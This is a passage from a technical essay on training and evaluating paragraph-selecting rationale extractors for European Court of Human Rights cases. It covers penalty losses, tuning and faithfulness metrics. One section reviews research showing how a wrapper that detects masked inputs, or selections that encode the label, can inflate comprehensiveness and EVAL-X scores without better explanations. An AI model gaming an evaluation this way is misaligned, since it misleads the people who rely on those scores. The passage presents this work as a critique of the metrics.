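This is 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions, and it has no margin to tune. The results on the development cases are averages over five runs, with silver rationales as the reference.

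| What the loss compares | Paragraphs selected (%) | Articles, micro-F1 | Silver F1 | Silver mRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification losses | 31.4 ± 1.9 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 5.8 | 38.4 ± 5.9 |
| Probabilities | 31.9 ± 1.4 | 73.1 ± 0.7 | 30.3 ± 3.0 | 32.6 ± 2.6 |
| Document vectors | 31.8 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 38.3 ± 2.3 | 41.2 ± 2.1 |

Chalkidis and colleagues designed the probability version to make the margin more intuitive, but it did worst. Without a comprehensiveness loss, the model had an mRP of 39.0 ± 4.9, so the probability version probably made the selections worse. The vector version improved on that baseline by only 2.2 points, which is less than the spread of the baseline's runs, though its results varied much less between runs. They kept the vector version for the test cases.

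The formula for the probability version suggests why that version might fail. For articles that nobody alleged, it requires the complement's probability to exceed the rationale's by the margin $h$. A good model gives these articles a probability near zero from either text, so the loss rewards false predictions from the complement. An average case has fewer than two allegations, so almost all the terms are of this kind. The formula as printed also lacks the maximum with zero, without which $h$ only adds a constant and has no effect on training.

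A further problem concerns how the loss enters the total. To train the model to predict from the complement, Chalkidis and colleagues add the complement's own classification loss with the same weight. For the original version, the two terms add up to

$$\max(L_p - L_p^c + h,\, 0) + L_p^c = \max(L_p + h,\; L_p^c).$$

The right-hand side never falls when the complement's loss rises, so if one optimiser minimises this sum over all parameters, as the formula implies, the selector gains nothing by removing evidence from the complement. That would fit the table, where the original version scores about the same as no comprehensiveness loss. The three-player game avoids the problem because the complement's classification loss trains only the complement predictor, and the comprehensiveness loss trains only the selector. An implementation of the court model should separate the two updates in the same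 way.

### What the vector version leaves open

The vector version has a different weakness because its formula does not include the label. Suppose the rationale's vector is (1, 0), the complement's is (0, 1), and the classifier scores an article by adding the two coordinates. The cosine is 0, so the penalty is at its minimum, but both vectors give the article the same score. For example, the rationale and the complement could describe different beatings by the police. Their vectors might differ even though the complement still contained enough evidence for an allegation under Article 3.

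The loss can also penalise harmless similarity. If every paragraph mentions the same prison, the two vectors may be alike even when only the rationale contains evidence. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* describes a related method, DARE, which reduces the mutual information between the rationale and the rest of the text.

A loss that treats each label separately would be closer to the aim. Brinner and Zarrieß penalise the complement's probability of each correct label only where it exceeds a cap $\alpha$:

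$$\max(\hat y_i^c - \alpha,\; 0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the example with Articles 3 and 6 gives a penalty of 0.1 for Article 3 and 0.4 for Article 6, so the larger penalty correctly falls on the main gap. Their model also has a separate mask for each label. The court model has one mask for all 40 articles but could still use the same penalty. We don't know whether this would improve its rationales.

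### When the evidence repeats

Even a well-designed comprehensiveness loss conflicts with sparsity when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose a case has 20 paragraphs, ten of which report extensions of the same detention, and any one of those ten is enough to predict Article 5. A sparsity target of 30 per cent allows the selector six paragraphs, so at least four of the ten stay in the complement, which then predicts the article as well as the rationale does. The margin loss is $h$ whether the rationale contains one relevant paragraph or six, so it can't help the selector choose between them.

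The penalty drops only when the selector takes all ten paragraphs. That overshoots the target by 20 percentage points and, at the court model's sparsity weight of 0.1, adds 0.02 to the total loss. With $h = 0.5$, the comprehensiveness weight would have to exceed 0.04 for the longer selection to lower the total loss. Training would also have to reach that selection even though adding the seventh, eighth or ninth paragraph raises the total loss each time.

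Ask Ubuntu forum questions show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, models with a third player selected 20 per cent of each question and used that text to find related questions. The 2016 selector reached a mean average precision of 48.6 from the rationale and 46.1 from the complement, and the introspective selector reached 48.6 and 48.4. The paper attributes the high complement scores to questions having more informative words than the selector could include, and possibly to training that stopped too early.

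A rationale's use determines how much of the repeated evidence it should include. A moderator explaining why a comment was removed needs every insult. A lawyer checking whether an allegation has any support may need only some of the relevant paragraphs, as the legal expert found when he reviewed his annotations of the court cases. Before adding the penalty, a developer can train a new predictor on the unselected text at several selection lengths. If its accuracy stays high until the selector has taken most of the text, the evidence is repetitive, and a short rationale cannot also be comprehensive.

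## Singularity, the weights and the comparison on court cases

The comprehensiveness loss compares a mask with only one alternative, its own complement. Suppose a case has 20 paragraphs, three of which support the alleged article, and the model gives that article a probability of 0.5 from one supporting paragraph, 0.7 from two and 0.8 from all three. The selector picks six paragraphs, including two of the supporting ones. The classification loss is then 0.36 from the rationale and 0.69 from the complement, so with a margin of 0.3 the comprehensiveness loss is zero. Swapping an irrelevant paragraph for the third supporting one would lower the rationale's classification loss to 0.22, but the comprehensiveness loss would stay at zero, so it gives the selector no incentive to make the swap.

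Chalkidis and colleagues added the singularity loss for this situation. It compares the model's mask with a random mask of the target size, which is redrawn for each case in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

### The loss and the overlap factor

Let $z$ be the selector's mask and $r$ the random one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{singularity}} = \gamma \, L_g(z, r), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \cos(z, r),$$

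where $L_g$ is any version of the comprehensiveness loss, with the random mask in place of the complement. In the version that compares classification losses, this becomes

$$\gamma \,\max(L_p - L_p^r + h,\; 0),$$

where $L_p^r$ is the classification loss from the random mask and $h$ is the margin.

The factor $\gamma$ is one minus the cosine of the two masks. The cosine is the number of paragraphs they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. If each mask selects six of 20 paragraphs, they share 6 × 6/20 = 1.8 on average. With that overlap, the cosine is 1.8/6 = 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.7. If the loss is 0.40 from the rationale and 0.50 from the random mask, and the margin is 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.40 − 0.50) = 0.14.

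Without this factor, the selector would sometimes incur an unavoidable penalty. If the random draw matched the selector's mask exactly, the two losses would be equal and the penalty would be the full margin, even if the mask were perfect. The factor makes the penalty zero in that case.

The factor also has a drawback. Suppose the random mask is the best possible one and differs from the selector's mask by a single paragraph. The cosine is 5/6, so $\gamma$ is only 0.17, about a quarter of its average value. The mask that could be most useful for training the selector to swap the right paragraph therefore gets very little weight.

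### How strong a random opponent is

A case with 20 paragraphs has 38,760 possible six-paragraph masks, and each epoch tests one of them. In the example with three relevant paragraphs, the random masks divide as follows.

| Relevant paragraphs in the random mask | Share of random masks (%) | Compared with a selection that has two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | Worse |
| 1 | 47.9 | Worse |
| 2 | 18.4 | Equal |
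| 3 | 1.8 | Better |

A selection with two relevant paragraphs is rarely compared with a better mask. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 epochs is about 30 per cent. The selection must beat the other mask by a margin, so equally good masks also trigger the penalty, which applies in about a fifth of epochs. Singularity therefore tests whether a mask is clearly better than a typical one, which is a much weaker condition than being the best.

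The test is most useful when evidence is rare. If only one of the 20 paragraphs matters, 70 per cent of random masks miss it, so a selector that finds it has a clear advantage. If any one of ten paragraphs is enough to predict the article, as in a case that reports ten extensions of the same detention, 99.5 per cent of random masks include at least one of them. The penalty then stays near $\gamma h$ whatever the selector does. Singularity therefore does not solve the problem that repeated evidence causes for the comprehensiveness loss.

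Beating a random selection can also mean little. Namazov and colleagues measured the F1 of their violation classifier when it received only extracted text. It scored 0.51 on random text, about what guessing would achieve with their two equally common classes. It scored 0.58 on MaRC's selections and 0.60 on ISR's, compared with 0.77 on the full text. Both methods beat random text, but the classifier still lost most of its advantage over guessing. Whole paragraphs chosen at random are probably a stronger baseline than random pieces of text.

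Training could use a harder test by drawing several random masks per case and comparing the selection with whichever one gives the best prediction. This would add little computation, because the court model encodes each case once and applies the mask afterwards. Each extra mask requires only another pooling step and another pass through the final classification layer. With ten random masks per case, at least one would contain all three relevant paragraphs in about 16 per cent of epochs, up from 1.8 per cent with one mask.

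### What the penalty changes in the selector

The selector can lower a penalty based on the complement by selecting paragraphs that contain evidence, since this removes them from the complement, but it has no such control over a random mask. In the version that compares classification losses, the selector can lower the singularity loss mainly by lowering $L_p$, which the ordinary classification loss already pushes it to do.

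While the penalty is positive, it multiplies this push by $1 + \lambda_r\gamma$, which is 1.35 when the weight $\lambda_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.7. Singularity therefore makes training concentrate on cases in which a random mask predicts nearly as well as the selected one. The extra push is useful when the selection is poor, but achieves little when the evidence is repetitive.

The selector can also lower the penalty by overlapping more with the random mask. It cannot foresee the draw, but a longer selection overlaps more with any draw. If the selector picks a share $s$ of the paragraphs and the random mask has the target share $T$, the average factor is

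$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{sT}.$$

With a target of 30 per cent, $\gamma$ is 0.70 when the model selects 30 per cent of the case and 0.58 when it selects 60 per cent. A longer selection also tends to contain more evidence than the fixed-size selection it is compared with. Both effects favour selecting more text, so singularity needs a sparsity penalty alongside it. Treating $\gamma$ as a constant in the backward pass removes the first effect.

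The training objective also includes $L_p^r$ itself, which trains the predictor on random masks and may help even without the comparison. A predictor trained only on the selector's choices learns nothing about the paragraphs the selector ignores, so it gives the selector little signal to change those choices. Random masks eventually expose the predictor to every paragraph. An ablation that keeps this term and removes the comparison could show which part of the method helps.

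### Three versions on the development cases

Singularity can use any of the three comparisons that Chalkidis and colleagues tried for comprehensiveness. The table gives the silver mRP on the development cases for both penalties. With neither penalty, the model scored 39.0.

| What the loss compares | Used for comprehensiveness | Used for singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Classification losses | 38.4 | 39.0 |
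| Probabilities | 32.6 | 42.6 |
| Document vectors | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Document vectors worked best against the complement and worst against a random mask, while the reverse was true of probabilities.

The formula for the vector version suggests why it fails here. It penalises any similarity between the rationale's vector and the random mask's vector, regardless of which predicts better. Six random paragraphs roughly summarise the case, so the penalty pushes the selection away from what the case is generally about. In a case about prison conditions, for example, most random masks will include a paragraph describing the cell, as will the best rationale. Differing from a random sample is unrelated to the aim of leaving no evidence outside the rationale, whereas differing from the complement is at least related to it.

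The probability version may do better here because the selector cannot change the random mask that its selection is compared with. It can lower the loss only by improving its own predictions, raising the probabilities of the alleged articles and lowering the others. When the comparison is with the complement, the selector can also lower the loss by leaving out paragraphs that produce false predictions.

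But the printed formula lacks the maximum with zero, which matters here too. Without it, the random mask's probabilities form a separate sum that the selector cannot change. Apart from the small effect through $\gamma$, the selector would receive the same gradient whether the random mask led to good or bad predictions. If the code follows the formula, the most successful version of singularity acts on the selector mainly as a second classification loss, and the comparison with a random mask has little effect.

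Chance may also explain part of the reversal. Without either penalty, mRP had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across training runs, so an average of five runs has a standard error of about 2.2. If all three versions were equally good and varied this much, the highest of their three averages would still be about 1.9 points too high. The probability version led the model without singularity by 3.6 points, so choosing the best of three could account for about half of that lead.

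### Tuning one weight at a time

Chalkidis and colleagues tuned the penalty weights one at a time, keeping those not yet tuned at zero. They started with sparsity, fixing its weight at 0.1, then tried continuity, which they dropped, before moving on to comprehensiveness and singularity.

Tuning one weight at a time takes much less computation than a full search. With five candidate values for each of four weights, a full search has 625 combinations, or 3,125 training runs at five runs each. Tuning the weights one at a time needs 17 different settings, or 85 runs.

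The drawback is that the best value for one weight can depend on the others. A sparsity weight of 0.1 was best when no other penalty opposed it. Comprehensiveness and singularity both favour longer selections, so a model that includes them might need a higher sparsity weight. Continuity might likewise have done less harm under a stronger sparsity penalty, but the search did not test continuity again after adding the other penalties.

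A second pass would catch some of these effects. After tuning all four weights, a builder can tune each one again with the others held at their new values, and stop when none of the weights changes. For the court model, this would still take far fewer runs than the full search.

### How the silver rationales enter

The selector trains only on the allegations, without labels for which paragraphs are relevant. However, the method is not fully unsupervised, because the silver rationales influenced the result. Their average length in the development cases set the sparsity target, and their agreement with the model's selections guided the choice between versions of a penalty.

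A builder who had only the allegation labels would have picked the comprehensiveness loss that compares probabilities, because it had the highest classification F1, by a tenth of a point. That version also had the lowest silver mRP of the three. Choosing by F1 would also have led the builder to switch off the sparsity penalty.

Applying these penalties to another kind of document therefore requires some reference rationales, even if only for tuning. Court cases and scientific papers contain citations that a program can look up, but many texts don't. For those texts, someone would have to mark the rationales in a development set by hand and keep that set separate from the test set.

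Chalkidis and colleagues did have a separate final test. They did not use the expert's gold rationales for tuning, so scores against those rationales are a better guide to the quality of the selections than the silver scores used to make the tuning choices.

### Results on the test cases

For comparison, Chalkidis and colleagues trained a model with silver supervision. It replaces the other penalties with one for differences between its mask and the silver rationale, so it learns directly from the paragraphs the court cites. The table shows how well the models agree with the expert on the 50 gold cases.

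| Model | Gold mRP | Points above random |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen paragraphs | 35.1 | 0 |
| Sparsity only | 51.9 | 16.8 |
| Silver supervision | 51.4 | 16.3 |
| Singularity | 53.6 | 18.5 |

Singularity scores highest, but sparsity alone achieves about nine tenths of its lead over random selection. The sparsity penalty ignores content, so most of that lead must come from the classification loss. A model trained to predict allegations from a third of a case learns to pick many of the paragraphs a lawyer would.

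The models' lead over chance may be larger than the table suggests. The expert marked 36 per cent of the paragraphs, and a random ranking of all of them would score about 36, close to the 35.1 reported. The models aim to select 30 per cent, and a random selection of that size would score about 30 under the usual definition of the measure. This target also caps the models' scores, as it did in *Knežević*. The cap is 83 where the expert marked 36 per cent of a case.

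The difference between singularity and sparsity alone is 1.7 points. If the 50 cases have about 25 paragraphs each, the expert marked roughly 450 paragraphs, and 1.7 per cent of that is about eight paragraphs. The scores are averages over five training runs, and the spreads between runs overlap. The difference is too small to establish that singularity leads to better evidence.

The ranking is not stable either. The sparsity-only model comes second on the gold cases, but it comes last in another set of results in the same paper, where the supervised model is omitted. Chalkidis and colleagues write that the ranking holds, but it does not hold for the sparsity-only model.

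A clearer benefit of singularity may be that results vary less between runs. With sparsity alone, a single training run could easily give a silver mRP of 34 or 44 on the development cases. A penalty that narrows this range is useful even if it barely changes the average, because most builders will deploy a single trained model. Training the predictor on random masks could plausibly narrow the range, since the predictor then depends less on whichever paragraphs the selector happened to select early in training.

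### Why supervision did not help

Silver supervision scored 51.4, half a point below a model trained without rationales. The gap is well within the noise, but the supervised model had reference rationales for 9,000 training cases, so one would expect it to score clearly higher.

This is probably because silver labels are unreliable. A model trained to reproduce the court's citations also learns their errors and omissions, so it will tend to select too little.

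The result shows that citations are a poor substitute for a lawyer's marks, at least as training data for this model. It does not show that supervision is useless, since training on a few hundred cases marked by lawyers might do better than any of the penalties, though it would cost far more than running a program over the court's decisions. The other models also depend on silver labels for their target and tuning, so the comparison is not between a method with silver labels and methods without them.

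### An unexpected effect on the comprehensiveness score

With sparsity alone, the comprehensiveness score (higher is better) was 0.181. Chalkidis and colleagues tested two comprehensiveness losses, and both lowered the score, to 0.171 and 0.156. The singularity penalty, which has a different purpose, raised it to 0.204.

The training objective is a likely explanation. A model trained with a comprehensiveness loss is also trained to predict from the complement. This makes it better at doing so, which lowers its score even if its selections are just as good. With singularity, the model is trained on random masks instead, which resemble the complement less because they are much shorter.

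If this is right, the lower scores don't prove that the comprehensiveness losses led to worse selections, and the higher score for singularity is not strong evidence that it led to better ones. An evaluator could separate the two effects by training one new classifier on texts with random paragraphs missing and using it to score every model's selections.

The differences are also small. Removing the rationale lowers the probability of a correct article by 20.4 percentage points with singularity and by 18.1 with sparsity alone. The paper doesn't report how much this score varies between runs, so a reader can't tell whether the 2.3-point gap exceeds that variation.

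### One expert and 50 cases

All the gold scores depend on one lawyer's judgement of which paragraphs belong in the rationale. A second lawyer could easily have disagreed about more than the eight or so paragraphs that account for the difference in score between singularity and sparsity alone.

Later work on the same court supports this concern. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) collected expert rationales for 50 cases from 2019 to 2022. The cases cover ten articles of the Convention and include, for each article, both findings of a violation and findings of no violation. Agreement between the experts varied from case to case. The paper looks closely at one case in which two experts predicted the same outcome but agreed less on the rationale, and another in which they agreed on the rationale but predicted different outcomes. In a further case, agreement was high for some of the alleged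 articles and low for others.

An average over 50 cases with one set of marks hides this variation. If two or three lawyers marked the same cases, an evaluator could report how well they agree and use that as the standard for the model. A score of 53.6 would be disappointing if the lawyers scored 90 against each other, but respectable if they scored 60.

In *K.I. v. Russia*, which Chalkidis and colleagues present as an example, the model trained with singularity still falls short of the expert's rationale. The figure's label refers to the comprehensiveness loss, so a reader could blame the wrong penalty. Such failures are to be expected at an mRP of 53.6, which means that the model misses, on average, nearly half of the expert-marked paragraphs it could have selected.

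### Beating a random mask for the wrong reason

Singularity favours text that predicts the label, whether or not that text is legally relevant. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that models trained on this court's cases rely substantially on text that correlates with the outcome but is legally irrelevant.

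Their clearest example comes from an older dataset for predicting whether the court found any violation. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning that the complaint failed a formal requirement and the court never considered its merits. The dataset labelled these cases "non-violation". Almost all of them open with the same formulaic sentence, which gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in a section that the dataset leaves out. A model can therefore recognise many non-violations from that sentence alone.

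A selector trained on that dataset could pick the formulaic sentence and beat almost every random mask that lacks it. The rationale would be short, its complement would predict worse, and the selector would satisfy all the penalties. But the sentence does not address whether the state violated anyone's rights. The court model predicts allegations instead, so this shortcut does not apply to it. Others might, such as a country's name, because applicants bring some kinds of complaint more often against certain states.

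Santosh and colleagues try to stop the model from learning such shortcuts. They first train small decision trees to predict the outcome from words and short phrases, collect the terms the trees use, remove those terms and repeat. A legal expert then sorts the collected terms into relevant and spurious ones, which takes much less time than marking paragraphs in hundreds of cases. The main model is trained against additional networks, which are trained to recover the spurious information from its internal vectors. It learns to make this information hard to recover while still predicting the outcome.

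They tested the resulting models on the 50 gold cases of Chalkidis and colleagues and on 50 more that their own expert marked. These models' focus matched the experts' marks better than the focus of models trained only to predict. This approach removes misleading clues, so it could be combined with singularity, which is used to find predictive text among the clues that remain.

### Use since 2021

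The gold cases have had a second use, but a limited search found no later work that reuses or replicates the singularity loss. Brinner and Zarrieß, and also Namazov and colleagues, cite the court paper without using the loss. *Breaking Free from MMI* does not list singularity among the usual constraints.

This absence leaves the case for singularity resting on one dataset, one network and a gain of 1.7 points. It is not evidence that the loss fails, since researchers may have had no reason to try it. A useful replication would compare sparsity alone, sparsity with practice on random masks, and the full singularity loss, with more than five runs of each. If adding the practice changed the results and adding the rest of the loss did not, a builder could keep the practice and drop the comparison, its margin and its overlap factor.

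## Checking whether the rationales are faithful

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both depend on a model's output on text with parts removed. If removing the rationale lowers the probability of the predicted class, the rationale may have contained evidence the model relied on. But the remaining text may also be so unlike the training data that the model's output is unreliable.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested whether masking hurts a model only by removing evidence or also by producing unfamiliar input. They trained RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, on ordinary classification tasks, then replaced every word of the input with the mask symbol. A model given only a text's length can still predict the most common class. The ordinarily trained models generally did worse than that, so lost evidence cannot account for all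 of the damage. Pretraining does expose these networks to the mask symbol, but usually on only 12 or 15 per cent of the words, and they can lose the ability to handle it when trained on a task.

Hiding paragraphs probably does less harm than hiding words. The court cases have between 5 and 259 paragraphs, so a 25-paragraph case with eight removed still looks like a shorter case. It can be odd in other ways, such as describing an appeal but no first trial.

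### Higher scores from the same rationales

If a network can tell when words have been removed from a text, it can treat that text differently from a complete one. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used this to raise both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving any explanation, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.

They took a trained classifier and a method for highlighting its important words, and counted the top 10 per cent of words as the explanation. They then trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether an input is a whole text, an explanation alone or a text with its explanation removed. For the last two it also identifies the label that the explanation belongs to. A wrapper around the classifier acts on the result:

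- For a whole text, it returns the classifier's normal output.
- For an explanation of "positive", it returns "positive" with a probability of 1.
- For a text that has lost its explanation of "positive", it returns "positive" with a probability of 0.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 from the whole text and 0.4 without the highlighted words, for a comprehensiveness score of 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second probability to 0, which raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible for that review, without changing the prediction or the highlighted words.

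| Comprehensiveness score | Films, before | Films, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

(Integrated gradients and LIME are two common ways of scoring words. The results for random words are identical on both datasets, so one set is probably a copying error.)

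After the change, random words score higher than any of the real methods did before it. The same happened on two other datasets, where the score for random words rose from 0.10 to 0.75 and from 0.04 to 0.91. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 on average for films and 0.20 for BoolQ. Sufficiency had less room to improve on films because the classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when given only the explanation.

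Classification F1 stayed at 92.4 for films and 58.4 for BoolQ. On the other datasets it fell by at most 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for fragments.

The experiment shows that a high score does not prove faithfulness when the builder controls the model and knows how an evaluator will cut the text. It does not show that honestly reported scores are worthless, because nobody would build this wrapper by accident. However, ordinary training can push a network mildly in the same direction. For example, the network can encode unselected paragraphs differently to lower the comprehensiveness loss that compares document vectors, without selecting better paragraphs.

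### What EVAL-X can detect

EVAL-X tests for degeneration, the failure in which the selection encodes the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained an earlier method, L2X, to classify handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it reached 96 per cent accuracy. One pixel's value is not enough to tell a 3 from an 8, but the selector can reserve one of the hundreds of pixel positions for each of the ten digits, and the predictor can learn which digit each position stands for.

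Training a new predictor on the selections does not expose this, because the predictor can learn the same list. Jethani and colleagues therefore train an evaluator on random selections, which include each part of the input with probability one half. These selections do not depend on the input, so their positions carry no information about the label and the evaluator has to learn from the content. The evaluator then classifies the selections being tested. If it is much less accurate than the original model, the selections were probably a code.

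Hsia and colleagues found two ways to pass this test on film reviews. They counted encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 per cent below the classifier's. Both methods start from the classifier's predicted label and otherwise ignore how the classifier reached it. The simpler one selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With one word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5 per cent, far below the classifier's 92.5, so the test detected the encoding. With ten words it was 83.7 per cent, just enough to pass, and with 100 words it was 92.4.

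This result is less damaging than it first appears. Words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, so the evaluator should accept them, even if the classifier used other words. EVAL-X tests whether a selection supports the label, which matters to a reader, but a selection can pass without being faithful.

The other method is harder to defend against. A builder who has the evaluator can search each review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label, so the selection passes perfectly. Without access to the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it on the same data and combined their votes. Judged by accuracy, the resulting selections passed at about 50 words or more. An evaluator should therefore stay secret until the builder has fixed the model, though secrecy offers limited protection if the training data is public.

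Including each part half the time also means that the evaluator rarely trains on selections as short as the rationales. The court model aims to select 30 per cent of paragraphs, but in a case of 25 paragraphs, only about 2 per cent of masks drawn this way select seven or fewer. For a beer review of 145 words with a rationale of 19, the evaluator would almost never train on a selection so short. A low score might then come from unfamiliar input again, which may also explain part of the 61.5 per cent for single words.

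### Why the court scores are hard to compare

Each penalty in the court model changes which inputs the model is trained on. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses a separate predictor for the complement in its three-player game. Chalkidis and colleagues describe one encoder and one output layer, and mention no second predictor. They don't state that the same output layer is used for every mask, but this is the natural reading because their objective adds the classification losses from the complement and the random mask to the main one.

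| Penalties | Inputs in training | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score | F1 from the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Rationale | 0.063 | 0.181 | 58.8 ± 1.5 |
| Sparsity, comprehensiveness (losses) | Rationale, complement | 0.069 | 0.171 | 59.0 ± 1.5 |
| Sparsity, comprehensiveness (vectors) | Rationale, complement | 0.043 | 0.156 | 59.6 ± 2.7 |
| Sparsity, singularity | Rationale, random mask | 0.040 | 0.204 | 55.9 ± 2.8 |
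| Silver supervision | Rationale | 0.053 | 0.191 | 56.7 ± 6.6 |

Training on complements could explain the low comprehensiveness scores in the second and third rows. Training with random masks about as long as a rationale could also explain why the singularity model has the best sufficiency score. Only the models in the first and last rows were trained on the same kinds of input, and their scores are close.

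Every model reaches an F1 of at least 55.9 from the complement, compared with 30.8 for a random classifier on this task. Plenty of evidence therefore remains outside all of these rationales, or leaks into the complement through the contextual vectors.

The full text may be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. In the printed objective, every classification loss is computed on masked text, so the output layer never trains on a whole case unless the selector picks all of it. This did no obvious harm with sparsity alone, since F1 was still higher for the entire input (73.1) than for the rationale (69.5). But the paper does not specify whether the model still applies its own mask when given the entire input, and the meaning of both scores depends on that.

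The pooling could also distort the scores. The printed formula multiplies each hidden paragraph's vector by zero, then takes the largest value in each position. If a case has two paragraphs, with values of −0.5 and −0.8 in some position, the full case gives −0.5, but hiding either paragraph gives 0. This change has nothing to do with lost evidence. It may be rare in long cases, and leaving hidden paragraphs out of the pooling would avoid it.

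### Putting the scores on a common scale

Even on familiar input, equally faithful explanations of two models can get different scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each output a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, so both models output 1 when all four features are present.

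They use a common variant of the comprehensiveness score, which removes the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the drops. For the first model the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, averaging 0.75. For the second they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, averaging 0.90. Both rankings of features are perfect, and the second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature.

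Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could give for that model and text, and to rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both toy models then score 1. The limits also differed widely between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared unscaled scores across models.

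Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed between 0.81 and 0.99 for explanation methods before and after rescaling, but for models it fell as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency. The paper recommends rescaling even when comparing two training runs of the same network.

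Searching for the limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is possible only for the shortest texts, so the search extends only the most promising orders, a method called beam search. With a beam of five orders, a text of 100 features took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and a text of 512 features took about ten minutes. One dataset needed a beam of 1,000 orders.

A paragraph selector makes the search easier, because an evaluator only needs the best and worst masks of the same size as the rationale. Suppose removing the rationale lowers the probability by 0.20 in two models. If masks of that size can lower it by 0.02 to 0.25 in the first model and by 0.05 to 0.60 in the second, the scaled scores are 0.78 and 0.27. An evaluator could try every such mask on the court model for a case of 20 paragraphs, because the model doesn't have to encode the case again for each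 one. A strict model that hides text before encoding would need the beam search.

A model that relies on few paragraphs has a higher limit, so rescaling also removes its advantage over a model that relies on many. The builder of these extractors may care about that difference, because the penalties are partly meant to make the model rely on few paragraphs. Edin and colleagues argue that relying on few paragraphs is a separate property and needs its own measure. Reporting the raw drop next to the scaled one would show both. Rescaling doesn't help with strange input, though, because the search for the limits also relies on masked text.

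### Making missing text normal

Madsen and colleagues address the strangeness of masked texts by training the model on both whole and masked ones. In each batch, they leave half of the texts whole. For each of the others, they pick a share between 0 and 100 per cent and mask that share of the words at random.

On 16 datasets, the new training did not reduce accuracy on whole texts, though it took about twice as many passes and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. With every word masked, the models were as accurate as always guessing the most common class. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test of whether masked texts produced unusual values inside the network. After the new training, masked texts consistently produced no unusual values that the test could detect, except on a few datasets at 100 per cent masking. Passing this test does not prove that there is no problem.

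They then masked words in order of the importance each method assigned, recomputing importance after each step, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. On short film-review sentences, the best method beat random masking by 56.4 points, averaged over all the proportions of words masked. A simple gradient method beat it by 12.2 points, while a variant of that method scored −3.7, which is worse than choosing words at random. Comparing scores with a random baseline can reveal explanations that perform this poorly.

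This approach suits the court model well. EVAL-X trains on selections of about half the text and singularity on selections of the target size, whereas training on a varying share of the text covers both rationales and their complements. The model tested is also the one people will use, which is not true when an evaluator retrains it. But the method cannot stop a dishonest builder from adding a detector like that of Hsia and colleagues.

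In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) use a generative model to fill the hidden parts with plausible content, and average the predictor's output over several fillings. They report more plausible selections than with blanks. Filling also makes it harder for the mask to act as a code, because the predictor's input no longer shows which parts were hidden. For court cases, the generator would have to write whole paragraphs of facts. If it invented a beating by the police, it would add evidence for Article 3 that the case does not contain, so the method would need a good generator and many fillings.

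*Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older scores, applying them to hospital data, where it selects hours of measurements and short pieces of radiology reports. Its predictor is trained with all the evidence present and then stays fixed, so it is not trained on sparse input. It still kept over 98 per cent of its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, with as few as five of these units. This is good evidence that five units can be enough, but weaker evidence for the selection method, because the search explicitly looks for units that reproduce the original prediction, which is nearly what sufficiency measures.

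Unlike the court model, their design prevents unselected units from influencing the prediction through their neighbours. It blanks out unselected hours before the network combines them and encodes each piece of report separately.

### Agreement with people is a separate question

None of these fixes involves human judgement, and better agreement with experts would not make them unnecessary. Chalkidis and colleagues infer from their modest agreement scores that the models rely partly on facts that do not justify the allegation. They found that models select references to medical examinations as support for Article 3, and appeals to higher courts as support for Article 5, even without concrete evidence of a violation.

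If the medical examination drove the prediction, the rationale was faithful. It exposed a shortcut, and a lawyer who read it would be right to distrust the prediction. A model that used the same shortcut but displayed the paragraphs an expert would pick would agree more with experts and mislead the lawyer. To find out whether a rationale is faithful, someone has to remove or rewrite the displayed paragraph and see whether the prediction changes.

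*From Dissonance to Insights* found that experts also differ among themselves, so a low score against one expert may partly reflect that expert's taste. Santosh and colleagues achieved a closer match with experts, which is a reason to think their models rely on better evidence, but what a model relies on still needs to be tested separately.

### A procedure for checking an extractor

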